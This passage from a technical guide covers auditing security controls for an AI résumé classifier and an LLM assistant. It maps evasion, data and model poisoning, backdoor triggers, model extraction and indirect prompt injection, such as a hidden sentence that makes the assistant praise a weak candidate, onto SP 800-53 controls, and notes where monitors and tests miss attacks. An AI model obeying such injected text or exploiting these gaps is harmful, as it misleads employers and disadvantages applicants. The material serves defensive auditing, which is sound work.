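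This arrangement makes updates easier. According to DoD, adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorisation, but a change in the system's risk should lead to one, and the authorising official decides. Engineers at the hiring company could easily call a retraining routine even if it moved 2,000 applicants across the cut-off. The company should therefore define in advance what counts as a change in risk, for example a new source of training data, or a retrained model that changes the outcome for more than 0.5% of a fixed set of test résumés.

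DoD also tells teams to retest the model after they fix a weakness in the infrastructure. This is sensible for résumé screening because a security patch to the software that extracts text from PDF files might change how it reads two-column layouts, which would change scores even though the classifier was the same.

The guide is weaker on what the model's evidence must show. DoD acknowledges that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" on which criteria are sufficient. It also says that authorising officials are not responsible for model performance, though performance figures should inform their decisions. This division makes sense for ordinary accuracy but is awkward for evasion, because resistance to evasion is a measure of how well a classifier performs under attack. A fully authorised system could therefore contain a model with very little test evidence. An auditor who hears that the hiring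 system "has its authorisation" should check what the authorisation package contains about the classifier.

When a system exchanges data with one outside its boundary, DoD requires an interconnection security agreement that describes the interaction and who has authority over it. The hiring company isn't bound by this rule, but it should have a similar agreement with its language model supplier. The agreement should specify which parts of a résumé the company sends, how long the supplier keeps them, and who must tell whom about an incident.

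### What the company can inherit from a supplier

A system inherits a control when it relies on a safeguard that somebody else implements. The hiring company can inherit emergency power and physical security almost entirely from its cloud provider. But Kressel and colleagues say controls on AI services are typically hybrid, meaning the provider implements part of each control and the customer implements the rest. They want the system's owner to work out the exact division when assigning and documenting the controls.

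For the assistant, the supplier can protect the model's weights, screen its training data, harden the model and record its versions. The company can only ask for evidence of this work, such as an independent assessment report that names the model version and the date, because a report on an older version is much less useful.

The company remains responsible for how it uses the model. It writes the assistant's instructions, decides which files the assistant can open, and keeps the logs. Kressel and colleagues list six controls against indirect prompt injection, including least privilege, monitoring and input validation. They assign all six to the platform, the layer that includes the application software, and none to the model. The company built that application, so it can inherit very little from the supplier here. Even an excellent test by the supplier would not cover this assistant reading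 these résumés under the company's instructions.

A model can also inherit controls from other systems inside the company. DoD notes that the infrastructure layer may pass controls on to the model, and the classifier can rely on the server's logins and encryption. It cannot inherit robustness this way, because securing the server does not make the classifier harder to fool.

In its draft outline for predictive AI, NIST assumes that threat modelling and quality metrics follow consistent methods whether a model comes from inside the system boundary, another part of the organisation or an outside vendor. This is a good standard to write into a contract, but a supplier may not already meet it. Responsibilities are also unsettled at the national level. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about an event with more than 400 participants, still lists clarifying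 the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI" is the US government's new abbreviation for AI, explained below.) Until these responsibilities are settled, the parties have to define them in the contract.

### SAFE-AI: crossing threats with parts of the system

MITRE published SAFE-AI in April 2025, before NIST had proposed its overlays. It divides every AI system into four elements:

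- The environment is the infrastructure, such as networks, computing and storage.
- The AI platform is the application software, the AI software and the operating system.
- The AI model is the program that turns inputs into outputs.
- The AI data is what developers use to train and tune the model.

The framework's main table has a row for each of 40 threats, many linked to ATLAS, MITRE's public knowledge base of attacks on AI. Each row describes the concern, lists SP 800-53 controls under the elements where they apply, and ends with the residual risk. An assessor finds the row for a threat and adds its controls to the security plan. The same control can appear under several elements and need different evidence for each. The framework also supplies interview questions for assessors.

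SAFE-AI selects 100 controls and control enhancements. The 36 it marks for models deal mainly with access, encryption, integrity, configuration and suppliers. They help against an attacker who wants to steal or overwrite the classifier, but less against one who only wants to fool it.

The row on evading a model shows the difficulty. Its three controls are all on the platform: AC-2(12) monitors accounts for unusual use, AC-4(15) detects unsanctioned information as it moves between security domains, and SI-10 validates inputs. An applicant who submits one carefully worded résumé uses an account normally, sends the kind of document the company asked for, and passes the format checks. Only SI-10 is in the moderate baseline, so a company at that level would have to add the other two, which would help little against this attack.

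Under residual risk, Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that "Carefully crafted malicious input is difficult to prevent", and they give the example of forms that reach a system at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, without passing a gatekeeper. Résumés reach the hiring classifier in much the same way. For a similar threat, altered documents, Kressel and colleagues suggest spot checks or having people review cases. The company could do the same for high-scoring résumés. One of the 100 controls, AC-4(9), covers human reviews, but the table assigns it to a threat involving software bots, not to evasion or altered documents.

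Choosing the controls involves a lot of judgement. For model poisoning, SAFE-AI lists a single control, SR-3, which concerns the supply chain, and refers readers to its row on insider threats for more. Pillitteri and Vassilev matched the same threat to eleven controls from the same catalogue. The hiring company trained its own classifier, so a control about suppliers would cover the software and data it bought, but not its own engineers or applicants. Two competent assessors using these two lists could carry out very different audits.

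### NIST's overlays: from attack identifiers to control text

NIST starts from its taxonomy of attacks and maps each attack and its known mitigations to controls in SP 800-53. It then identifies the controls that an organisation should already have because they are in the moderate baseline. Finally, it tailors the selected controls to a use case. Each entry in the NIST outline gives the stage of the model's life at which the control applies, the assumptions behind it, and the identifiers of the relevant attacks.

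Tailoring can change a control's requirement, fill in its organisation-defined parameters, or add to the discussion section that explains it. The outline gives draft text for 11 controls and lists another 48 by name only. The following are among the most relevant for an auditor:

- RA-5, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning, has a blank for how often to scan. NIST proposes "at system deployment, after significant AI model or pipeline changes", and also at intervals that the organisation sets from its risk assessment.
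- SA-15(1), Quality Metrics, suggests using metrics as benchmarks for resilience against known attacks. NIST does not expect organisations to deploy models "unless they meet the organization-defined quality metrics".
- SI-4(2), real-time analysis in system monitoring, says that automated methods identify "attempts to subvert the model (i.e., poisoning, evasion)" and alert the appropriate staff, using thresholds that the organisation chooses.

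SA-15(1) is the closest of the 11 to an acceptance criterion. A hiring company that followed it would set its own limit on how many deceptive résumés may get through, test the classifier, and hold back any version that failed. The draft text for RA-5 is similarly open, because it fills one blank partly with another blank and people could disagree about which retrainings are "significant".

NIST has not changed the requirement in any of the 11 controls. It fills in a parameter for RA-5 and otherwise adds only to the discussion sections. An assessor who judges a system strictly by its control statements would therefore apply nearly the same test as before. The hiring company can avoid this by copying the useful parts of the discussion into its security plan as requirements.

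Some of the draft also needs correcting. The text for SI-4(2) mentions evasion but lacks that attack's identifier, so an auditor searching the overlay by attack identifier would miss the control. NIST proposes SI-10(5), which restricts inputs to trusted sources, even though the overlay's résumé-screening case explicitly involves input from the public.

The assumption about the moderate baseline is worth checking in every audit. NIST may select an enhancement assuming that the organisation already has the base control, but a company that has tailored its baseline may have removed that control. If the hiring company had dropped SI-10 because it was worried only about confidentiality, SI-10(3) would lack the base control it extends. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it.

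#### Where the project stands

The overlays are voluntary and running late. NIST originally hoped to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The January 2026 outline moved the target to the third quarter, April to June 2026, and set out a series of five reports:

| Report | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
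| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
| IR 8605D | AI agents, alone or in groups |

NIST planned to finish all five in 2027 if it had the resources. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no public draft of any of them when it was updated on 20 October 2026. The January outline is still the latest text.

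That update also renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The reason is an executive order of 29 September, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaces the term "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies now write "super intelligence" and "SI". The new name can mislead, because the project still covers quite modest systems. Predictive AI remains one of its five use cases, and NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page from before the change, gives résumé review as an example. NIST has not altered its older documents, so auditors should search under both names.

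### A threat table for the hiring system

The company can combine the two methods in a short table. DoD's guide is harder to use here because, for the deployment stage, it lists 23 threats beside one general mitigation and lists the controls separately. A reader therefore cannot trace any threat, including evasion, to the controls meant for it.

The last column below asks what could still happen if every listed control worked perfectly. The NIST column includes only controls with draft text.

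| Threat | SAFE-AI | NIST outline | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | AC-2(12) unusual account use; AC-4(15) unsanctioned information; SI-10 input validation | CM-4 impact analyses; SA-11(2) threat modelling; SA-15(1) quality metrics; SA-15(8) reuse of threat information | A valid résumé with misleading wording clears the cut-off |
| Data poisoning | SC-7 and SC-8 network protection; AC-14 actions without login; CM-7 least functionality; SI-4 monitoring; SI-10 | AC-6 least privilege; CM-2 baseline configuration; RA-5 scanning; SA-11(2) | People submit poisoned applications in the normal way |
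| Model poisoning | SR-3 supply chain controls | AC-6; CM-2; RA-5; SA-11(2); SI-3(8) unauthorised commands | An engineer with legitimate access trains a tampered version |
| Indirect prompt injection | AC-6; AU-6 log review; CM-5 limits on who may make changes; SI-3 malicious code; SI-4; SI-10 | None, since the assistant belongs under the planned IR 8605B | A hidden sentence makes the assistant praise a weak candidate |
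| Membership inference | No separate row; the nearest is disclosure of sensitive information, with AC-4 information flow, AC-6, SC-28 stored data and others | SC-7(10) preventing exfiltration | Ordinary outputs suggest that a certain person once applied |
| Model extraction | AC-3 access enforcement; AC-6; SC-28 and others | SC-5(3) denial-of-service monitoring; SC-7(10); SI-4(2) | A coaching firm learns from the results of many real applications |

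Every row has an entry in the last column, but some entries matter more than others. Least privilege, for example, helps a great deal against prompt injection. If the assistant can read only one résumé and cannot send messages, a hidden instruction may make it give undeserved praise but cannot make it leak other applicants' files. The SAFE-AI controls hardly limit evasion, and the NIST controls would help against it only if the company used them to set a test and enforced the result.

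### Where the mappings leave gaps

A mapping can also omit controls. SAFE-AI's list of 100 controls leaves out CA-7 (continuous monitoring), SA-11 (developer testing), SI-19 (de-identification) and the whole PT family, which covers processing personal information. It includes CA-8 (penetration testing) but marks it only for the environment and the platform. SAFE-AI and the NIST outline add a leading zero to single-digit identifiers, so CA-7 appears as CA-07.

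| Control | SAFE-AI | DoD guide, for models | NIST outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA-7 Continuous monitoring | Absent | Deployment and monitoring | Proposed, no text yet |
| CA-8 Penetration testing | Environment and platform only | Development, but not deployment | Proposed, no text yet |
| SA-11 Developer testing | Absent | Development | Draft text for SA-11(2); two more enhancements proposed |
| SI-19 De-identification | Absent | Absent | Two enhancements proposed, including differential privacy |
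| PT family | Absent | Design and development | Four controls proposed |

Some of these gaps are less serious than they look, because CA-7 and SA-11 belong to the moderate baseline and the hiring company should have them anyway. Kressel and colleagues regard the monitoring step of the Risk Management Framework as largely unaffected by AI, which probably explains why they left out CA-7. But their list includes other controls from the same baseline, and it is meant to show assessors where AI needs extra attention. Without that guidance, the company could monitor its servers under CA-7 and pass the assessment without ever tracking whether the classifier's scores were drifting.

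The framework's descriptions often recommend more than its controls require. The entry on model poisoning recommends continuous testing and a baseline for model performance, but SR-3 requires neither. The entry on sensitive data recommends anonymisation, but no listed control covers it directly. An assessor who reads only the control columns will miss the good advice in the description column.

Penetration testing is the most worrying of these gaps because nothing in SAFE-AI's mapping requires a penetration tester to attack the model. A tester could still reach the model through the platform, and other parts of the framework do cover model testing. It mentions using red teams to find unknown failures, lists CA-2, a general control on assessments, for models, and includes interview questions about how the organisation tests them. But CA-8, the penetration testing control, is only in the high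 baseline, so the hiring company would have to add it deliberately. If the company then followed SAFE-AI's markings, it might pay for a thorough test of its servers and upload page and receive a clean report even though the tester never submitted a deceptive résumé.

DoD covers models better here, but it lists penetration testing for them only during development, even though attack methods keep improving after deployment and the company will retrain its classifier several times. DoD describes its tables as a starting point and leaves the final selection to the organisations that use them. This flexibility helps because the development table lists all 33 enhancements of SA-8, a control on engineering principles, and a small company that tried to implement them all would have little time left for testing.

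The hiring company should therefore add CA-8, name both the classifier and the assistant in the written scope, and test again after any significant retraining. It should extend CA-7 and SA-11 to the models and consider SI-19 and the PT controls for the 50,000 applications. The AI Controls Matrix, its main set of criteria, already has MDS-06 and MDS-07 for attack analysis and hardening, and these fit the evasion row better than anything in SAFE-AI. The company should report whatever remains in the table's last column to the official who authorises the system. For evasion, the official needs to know how often a résumé gets through and how much effort that takes, not just that it may happen.

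## Turning a control into an audit procedure

The hiring company now has its criteria, its system boundary and a table of threats. But an auditor can't do much with a requirement like "Check the validity of the following information inputs" without an assessment procedure, the steps for deciding whether a control is in place and works. NIST provides procedures for the SP 800-53 controls in a companion volume, SP 800-53A, and released the current edition in January 2022 to match the 2020 catalogue (NIST, 2022). In its announcement of the draft, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), NIST wrote that control assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results".

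### Examine, interview and test

SP 800-53A gives assessors three methods: examine, interview and test. Examining means reading policies and design documents, inspecting settings and logs, or watching people work. Interviews are with the people who build or run the system. Testing means running a mechanism under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. Each procedure suggests documents, people and mechanisms for each method, and the assessor chooses among them.

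Testing is the hardest of the three assessment methods to apply to a learned model because it needs an expected result. If somebody uploads a program disguised as a résumé, the upload page should reject it. But a genuine résumé has no expected score, so the assessor can't judge the model's score until somebody defines acceptable behaviour.

Each procedure also breaks its control into determination statements, which the assessor marks "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". A finding of "other than satisfied" covers missing evidence as well as faults. SI-10 has two statements. ATO Pathways' *SI-10* reproduces the wording of the first, which concerns the blank in the control and requires that inputs "requiring validity checks are defined". The second requires the system to check those inputs. Almost any definition satisfies the first statement. The hiring company satisfies it by listing résumé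 files and form fields, and the statement doesn't require the assessor to ask whether the list is a good one.

The assessor also has to decide how thorough to be. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a set of online notes on SP 800-53A, defines depth as the rigour and detail of the work, and coverage as its breadth, including how many mechanisms and people it involves. Each can be basic, focused or comprehensive. A basic test assumes no knowledge of the system's internals, while a comprehensive one assumes extensive knowledge of them. At the hiring company, a basic assessment might involve uploading five bad files and talking to one engineer. A comprehensive one might involve studying the classifier's parameters and trying attacks on résumés for every kind of job.

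Whoever commissions the audit can often choose its depth and coverage, which NIST describes as "customer-defined" in a related guide for organisations outside the federal government. The hiring company should write both into the engagement letter, because a basic assessment and a comprehensive one can both produce a finding of "satisfied".

### SI-10 rewritten for the hiring classifier

NIST's procedure for SI-10 is still worth running, since a broken file check is a real fault. The auditor also needs a robustness claim to cover the classifier. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an explicit assertion that an identified system or component will maintain stated behaviour under specified conditions, judged by stated acceptance criteria. "The classifier is robust" does not meet this definition, because no test result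 could contradict it.

An auditor can't add a requirement halfway through an audit, so the company has to put the new text in its security plan beforehand. It can do this by adding "the wording of résumés" to the inputs listed under SI-10. The same procedure then supplies evidence for MDS-07, the AICM's control on hardening. It could look like this:

| Part | Text for the hiring classifier |
|---|---|
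| Claim | Version 7 of the classifier, with its current text extraction, keeps at least 95% of rejected résumés below the cut-off when applicants reword them without changing any facts |
| Conditions | The tester sees the score after each attempt and gets 20 attempts per résumé; the cut-off score stays where it was in the last hiring round |
| Examine | Threat analysis, earlier test reports including failed ones, release records, the approval of the 95% figure |
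| Interview | The engineer who trained version 7, the manager who approved it, and a recruiter who uses the scores |
| Test | The auditor draws 300 résumés at random from last year's 160,000 rejected ones, and a tester tries to lift each over the cut-off |
| Acceptance criterion | No more than 8 of the 300 cross the cut-off |
| Failure | 9 or more cross, or the company cannot show that version 7 is the version in use |

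The limit is 8 rather than 15 (5% of 300) because the rate in a sample can fall below the true rate by chance. If the tester could lift exactly 5% of all rejected résumés, a random 300 would include 8 or fewer that could be lifted only about 3% of the time. A result of 8 therefore supports the claim with at least 95% confidence, but a result of 9 does not, because the chance of 9 or fewer is about 6%. This confidence applies only to the methods the tester used, and a better attack could succeed more often.

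Someone has to check that the rule about facts is followed, because an applicant who invents a degree would fool a recruiter too, and that is a different problem from a classifier that overvalues certain phrases. Two recruiters could compare each successful résumé with the original and discard any that make new claims. They should not be told how many successes the company can tolerate.

The auditor should also decide before the test what happens if the classifier fails. If the company retrains the classifier on the résumés that got through and repeats the test on the same 300, the classifier will probably pass whether or not it handles other résumés better, so a retest should use a fresh sample. The company should also keep the failed results so that a later auditor can see how many attempts it took to pass.

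### Two published sets of AI procedures

Auditors can start from the questions for assessors in MITRE's SAFE-AI framework and the auditing guidelines that the Cloud Security Alliance issued for the AICM in June 2026. These are useful for different parts of the work, but neither would replace the test above.

#### SAFE-AI's questions and answers

Kressel and colleagues provide sets of "canned interview questions, along with expected answers", arranged by control and by the framework's four system elements. The answers contain blanks in square brackets for the interviewee to fill in. Assessors are meant to add the questions to their assessment plan, and the framework leaves the normal reporting requirements unchanged.

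For SI-10, the questions about the model cover how the organisation knows nobody has tampered with it, what input checks the organisation performs, and how it updates its prompt filters. The expected answer to the first question mentions hashes, which reveal whether a file has changed. The third question is relevant only to the assistant. None of the three would lead an interviewer to ask whether a well-formed résumé can mislead the classifier.

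The closest question, under SI-3 (the control on malicious code), is how the organisation evaluates the model's robustness against adversarial attacks. The expected answer is that models "are regularly evaluated for robustness against adversarial attacks by [methods]". This wording already includes "regularly", so the interviewee has to supply only the method. An engineer at the hiring company could fill the blank with "manual review" and complete the answer without giving a date, a result or a model version.

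Another question, under SI-7, is how the organisation uses adversarial training and robust optimisation to test its models. Both are training methods, and using them does not show whether the training worked. Owotogbe and colleagues separate techniques that improve robustness from activities that assess it, and an auditor should do the same. If the hiring company answers that it used adversarial training, the auditor should ask how the trained model performed when it was attacked.

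Some of the sets are better. Under SI-4, the expected answer on poisoned data gives concrete steps that an auditor could turn into a procedure fairly quickly: build a test set that people have checked, compare the model's results with it, judge how serious the deviations are, trace their source and alert the security office. For most of the other questions, a good follow-up is to ask to see the most recent example of the work.

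#### The AICM auditing guidelines

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) depend much more on records. Under AIS-04, the control on secure development, auditors first read the company's policies and interview the model developers. They then obtain an inventory of all the models that the company developed or modified during the audit period, and check that it is complete by comparing it with training logs, model repositories and deployment pipelines. Finally, they select a representative sample of these models and confirm that each went through adversarial testing, a privacy evaluation and a bias assessment before release.

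This sequence is sound because a company that forgot to test a model may also have forgotten to list it, so a sample from the company's own list could miss the worst cases. However, the Alliance's guidelines give no sample size and let the auditor decide what "representative" means.

MDS-07 is the control that should cover the classifier's resistance to attack. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors examine the provider's approach to hardening, verify that it has applied suitable techniques, and review its test procedures and results. They should also confirm that the techniques "effectively mitigate identified vulnerabilities" and that the provider has documented and approved any loss of performance. These steps do not include auditors running their own attack, and they set no threshold for "effectively". If the company reports that hardening cut the success rate of rewording attacks from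 60% to 40%, auditors could disagree about whether that is effective.

The Cloud Security Alliance has separate guidelines for companies that build applications, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026). For MDS-07, they cover protections around the model, such as input checks and output filters, and how the provider tests its application interfaces. The hiring company has both roles for its classifier, so its auditor should use both sets of guidelines.

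The guidelines also contain some editing errors. In the set for application providers, the steps for MDS-03 (model documentation) duplicate those for MDS-09 (digital signatures), so an auditor who followed them would check signatures twice and never review the model's documentation. In the set for model providers, the introduction to MDS-13 refers to a different type of provider. Auditors should read each control's specification before following its steps.

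| | SAFE-AI question sets | AICM auditing guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | Interview | Examination of records, with interviews |
| Evidence on robustness | A description of the organisation's methods | The provider's own test procedures and results |
| Auditor attacks the model | No | No |
| Pass mark for robustness | None | None |
| Best use | Preparing interviews | Drawing up a list of records to request |

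### When the company sets its own pass mark

Both sets leave the threshold to somebody else, usually the organisation under audit. Suppose the hiring company decides that a tester may reword each rejected résumé once and that up to 30% may then cross the cut-off. It runs the test honestly, finds that 22% do, documents everything and has a manager sign the report. The auditor finds an approved criterion, a proper test, accurate records and a result within the limit. The company meets its criterion even though a single rewording can get more than one in five rejected résumés past the cut-off.

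A strict-looking percentage can have the same weakness. The company could allow only 2% but choose test résumés from the bottom of the ranking, which hardly any rewording would lift over the cut-off. It could also limit the tester to one attempt, hide the scores, or count a success only if the résumé reaches the top 5%. Each choice makes the percentage easier to meet, so the auditor has to review the whole claim, not just the percentage.

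Still, there are good reasons to leave thresholds open. Owotogbe and colleagues argue that standards bodies should set common requirements for supporting a robustness claim rather than mandate a single test, metric or threshold. They say methods and thresholds should be adaptable to the domain, system type, risk level and setting. A 5% attack success rate might be tolerable in a tool that sorts newsletters but not in one that reads medical scans. Some of the practitioners they surveyed also worried about overburdening low-risk systems and holding back new evaluation methods. A fixed threshold could quickly become outdated as attacks improve, and developers would have a reason to tune their models to the official test.

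These are convincing arguments against one universal number, but they don't show that a company should be free to choose its number without explaining it. Owotogbe and colleagues would have standards require organisations to justify their choices. An auditor can press for that justification in several ways:

- Check the date. The company should have approved the criterion before it saw any results. Document histories and emails will often settle this.
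- Convert the percentage into people. Five percent of 160,000 rejected applicants is 8,000, which is equal to a fifth of the 40,000 interview places. Not all of them would try to game the system, and the cut-off would rise if they did. Even so, a manager who accepted "5%" without much thought may hesitate over 8,000.
- Run the same test on a version of the classifier without the hardening. If that version also passes, the criterion is too weak to show that the hardening achieved anything.
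- Vary the conditions. If 3% of résumés get through after 20 attempts and 25% after 40, the result depends heavily on a number that somebody may have picked for convenience.
- Ask who bears the cost of a wrong decision. The company loses little when one adequate candidate displaces another, but the displaced applicant loses an interview and has no say in the threshold.

Someone outside the company can also fill in the blank. Cloudaware's *SI-10 Information Input Validation (M)(H)* reproduces a rule from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, that requires providers to validate all information inputs and document any exceptions. Providers therefore can't satisfy SI-10 by validating only a short list of inputs they chose themselves. A regulator or large customer could restrict a robustness threshold in the same way, for example by requiring at least 20 attempts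 per résumé.

If the company keeps a weak threshold anyway, the auditor may have to record the criterion as met. The report can still give the limit, the measured result and the conditions next to that finding, for example "Met (limit 30%, result 22%, one attempt)".

Lowering the threshold also makes the test harder to pass by luck. If the company lowered it from 5% to 1% and kept the sample of 300, even one successful résumé would leave the claim unsupported at 95% confidence. The company could allow for a few successes by testing more résumés, but this would cost more. The extra cost is a legitimate reason to discuss the threshold before testing starts, though not to choose a loose one.

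### What the auditor can see

The strength of a test depends on the auditor's access. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, and white-box access adds the model's internals. Outside-the-box (documentary) access covers code, data, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

| Access | In the hiring system | What it permits | What remains uncertain |
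|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit résumés and read the scores | Measuring behaviour on chosen inputs, including simple attacks | Whether failures exist that the auditor did not happen to try |
| White-box | Inspect and run a copy of the classifier with its weights | Finding influential words directly and building stronger attacks | Where the training data came from and how the company uses the scores |
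| Documentary | Read training records, code, logs and all internal test reports | Tracing data, finding omitted results and checking approvals | Whether the records match what the model actually does |

Query access limits how many changes a tester can try in practice. If a tester considers five alternatives for each of 100 words in a résumé, there are 500 ways to change one word and 123,750 ways to change two, and 20 queries cover hardly any of them. If the classifier is a neural network, a tester with its weights can estimate how much each word affects the score and use the 20 queries on the most promising changes. The estimate is rough for text, but it is usually a much better guide than guessing.

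This makes a clean result from black-box testing hard to interpret. The classifier may resist rewording, or the tester may have looked in the wrong places. Backdoors are even harder to test for. A tester who doesn't know which fictitious certificate triggers a high score could send a million queries without finding it. Searching the training data for unusual phrases linked with good outcomes might reveal it, but that requires documentary access.

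Documents also show what the company chose not to report. An engineer might have run twelve evaluations of the classifier and put only the best one in the audit file. Querying the classifier can't reveal the other eleven, but logs of the test runs may. But an auditor who only reads documents has to trust that the tests measured what they were reported to measure, so it helps to rerun at least one test.

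Owotogbe and colleagues conclude from earlier research on audit access that an audit's findings depend on the information and access available. They want a written access policy that sets out what the auditor can inspect, for how long, and how any restrictions limit the conclusions. The company holds the weights and records for the hiring classifier, so it has little reason to refuse white-box access under a confidentiality agreement. The assistant's supplier may allow only queries, in which case the auditor should limit the finding to the behaviour observed and ask the supplier for test reports.

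### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

Even an excellent test is of little use if the company deploys a different model from the one tested. This can happen without dishonesty, for example when engineers send the auditor a copy from the test server, retrain the classifier the following week, and forget to mention it.

The AICM controls on checksums and signatures help here. Besides the file comparison that a checksum allows, a valid signature shows that whoever holds the signing key approved the file. For applications, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors verify that the provider checks integrity before deployment and keeps checking during operation, and that it verifies signatures when it loads a model. An auditor of the hiring system could go further and check the match directly:

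1. Compute a checksum of the classifier file before the test and write it in the working papers.
2. Watch an engineer compute the checksum of the file on the live server, and compare the two.
3. Do the same for the text extraction software and the settings, because a change in either can alter scores even if the classifier file stays the same.
4. Send 50 fixed résumés through both the tested copy and the live system and compare the scores. The company must label these as test records and keep them out of the ranking, or they could displace real applicants.
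5. Repeat the comparison on a later date that the engineers don't know in advance.

The fourth step catches problems that checksums miss. For example, the right file may be on the server while the program loads an older copy from elsewhere. The scores should match apart from tiny rounding differences, and an unexplained gap means the test results may not apply to the live system.

An auditor covering a whole year also needs to know which version of the model made each decision. Under the model providers' guidelines, auditors check that logs are tied to specific model versions and deployments. For example, the auditor can pick some applicants from March, read the version number beside each score, and look for that version's test report. If the company used four versions during the year and tested only the last, the audit has evidence only for the part of the year when that version was in use.

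The supplier's language model is harder to check, because the hiring company can't compute a checksum of a file it doesn't have. It can record the version identifier that the supplier reports with each answer, and its contract can require notice of changes. Fixed test questions may reveal a large change, but a language model can word its answers differently each time, so small differences are weak evidence that the model has changed. The auditor should date these results and not present them as evidence about later versions.

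### How many records to sample

The guidelines don't cover how much an auditor can conclude from the AICM's sampling step when the sample contains no failures. Suppose the hiring company recorded 300 changes to its classifier during the year, counting retrainings, new settings and updates to the text extraction. Its policy requires a robustness test before each change goes live. The auditor picks 25 changes at random, and all 25 have a test report.

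Even if 25 randomly chosen changes all had the test, up to about 11% of all changes could still lack it, at 95% confidence. For this company, that is more than 30 untested changes. If a share *p* of all changes lacks the test, the chance that 25 random changes all have it is (1 − *p*)^25. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 0.113.

| Changes sampled, all with the test | Share that could still lack it, at 95% confidence |
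|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The table assumes a random sample from a large number of changes. An auditor learns more from a sample of the same size when there are fewer changes. If the company had made only 40 changes and a sample of 25 was clean, the auditor could conclude with the same confidence that at most 2 of the 40 were untested. Checking the other 15 would probably be easier than explaining the statistics.

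One missing report among the 25 would raise the limit to about 18%. If nobody can produce the report for a sampled change, the auditor should count it as missing. The auditor shouldn't replace the change with another one because the engineer was on holiday or the file was hard to find, since the missing records may be the ones that matter.

The calculation is valid only if the auditor draws the 25 changes at random from a complete list. A larger sample doesn't help if the company chooses the changes or leaves some off the list. If the deployment log shows 312 releases but the list has only 300 changes, the auditor should look at all 12 unlisted releases before drawing any sample, because they are the most likely to have skipped the test.

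Random sampling also gives every change the same chance of being selected, although a full retraining can affect far more applicants than a new file-size limit. If the company retrained the classifier 12 times, the auditor can check all 12 retrainings and sample from the other 288 changes. A test report shows only that somebody ran a test. To find out whether the tests were any good, the auditor has to read some of the reports closely and repeat one or two of the tests.

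### The 44 requirements for a robustness audit

In an October 2026 study, Owotogbe and colleagues tried to list everything a robustness audit should cover. They began with 2,890 records from academic searches, kept 74 papers, and derived 43 requirements from them. They call these "meta-requirements" because each describes what an auditing framework should support without prescribing a method. They then invited 1,720 people with relevant experience to rate the requirements and received 128 usable responses.

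About 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", and all 43 requirements stayed on the list. Checking data quality got 87.5% agreement, while hardening a model during training got 73.4%. The written comments led mostly to clearer wording. Two respondents also pointed out that the list neglected external models and other supplied components, which led to a 44th requirement. Nobody rated it because it was added after the survey.

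This support is weaker than it appears from the numbers. About 40% of respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and another 41% had one to three years. Only 42 of the 128 said they had taken part in AI robustness auditing or assessment specifically. More than half were aged 18 to 24. It is also easy to agree that an audit should check data quality or document its findings, and rating requirements doesn't force anyone to choose between them when time is short. The literature search may also have missed purely technical work on robustness, because for most databases it required terms such as "interview" or "survey".

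Most importantly, nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits, so it isn't known whether auditors who use the list find more faults or agree with each other more often. An organisation that treated all 44 as mandatory would be relying on opinion about what should help.

The list is already useful, though, as a checklist for finding omissions. Checking the SI-10 procedure for the hiring classifier against it reveals at least three gaps. The list requires measuring trade-offs, but the procedure has no step for checking whether hardening made the classifier less accurate or less fair. The list also requires coverage of relevant groups. If 4% of rejected applicants wrote their résumés in a second language, a random sample of 300 would include only about 12 of them, too few to show whether the classifier is easier or harder to fool on such résumés. The auditor could draw a separate, larger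 sample from that group.

The third gap is that the procedure names version 7 but doesn't specify when its result expires. Several respondents wanted changes in the system or its risks to trigger a new assessment, and one cautioned against reassessing after every minor change. The company could repeat the test after any retraining that counts as a change in risk under its own rules, and whenever someone publishes an attack that the tester did not try.

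## Testing a classifier against manipulated inputs and training data

An auditor can cite three controls in SP 800-53 to justify asking for an attack on the hiring classifier. The moderate baseline includes none of them, so the company has to select them itself.

SA-11(2) requires a system's developer to model threats and analyse vulnerabilities during development and later testing. NIST leaves blanks for background information (such as known threats), tools and methods, the breadth and depth of the analysis, and the acceptance criteria for the evidence. SA-15(1) requires the developer to define quality metrics at the start of development and later provide evidence of meeting them, so a company that picks its robustness metric after training fails part of the control.

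CA-8 requires penetration testing of named components at a set frequency. NIST describes a standard method that begins with an analysis based on full knowledge of the system, which is a good reason to give the tester the classifier's weights. But the expertise NIST lists for penetration testers is in network, operating system and application security. A tester with that expertise may never have attacked a classifier, so the company should require that experience in the contract.

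| Control | Blank | Possible entry for the hiring classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SA-11(2) | Tools and methods | Word substitution guided by the weights; added sentences; a search that uses only scores |
| SA-11(2) | Acceptance criteria | Robust accuracy of at least 60% on weak résumés |
| SA-15(1) | When to provide evidence | Before each release |
| CA-8 | Frequency and components | Yearly and after significant retraining; classifier and text extraction |

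### The threat model

The tester first defines a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and may change. The tester then chooses attacks that use this knowledge, measures accuracy under attack, and compares the result with the criterion. NIST's taxonomy is a useful template for the threat model. A new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), is open for comment until 18 December, so the company should record which edition it used.

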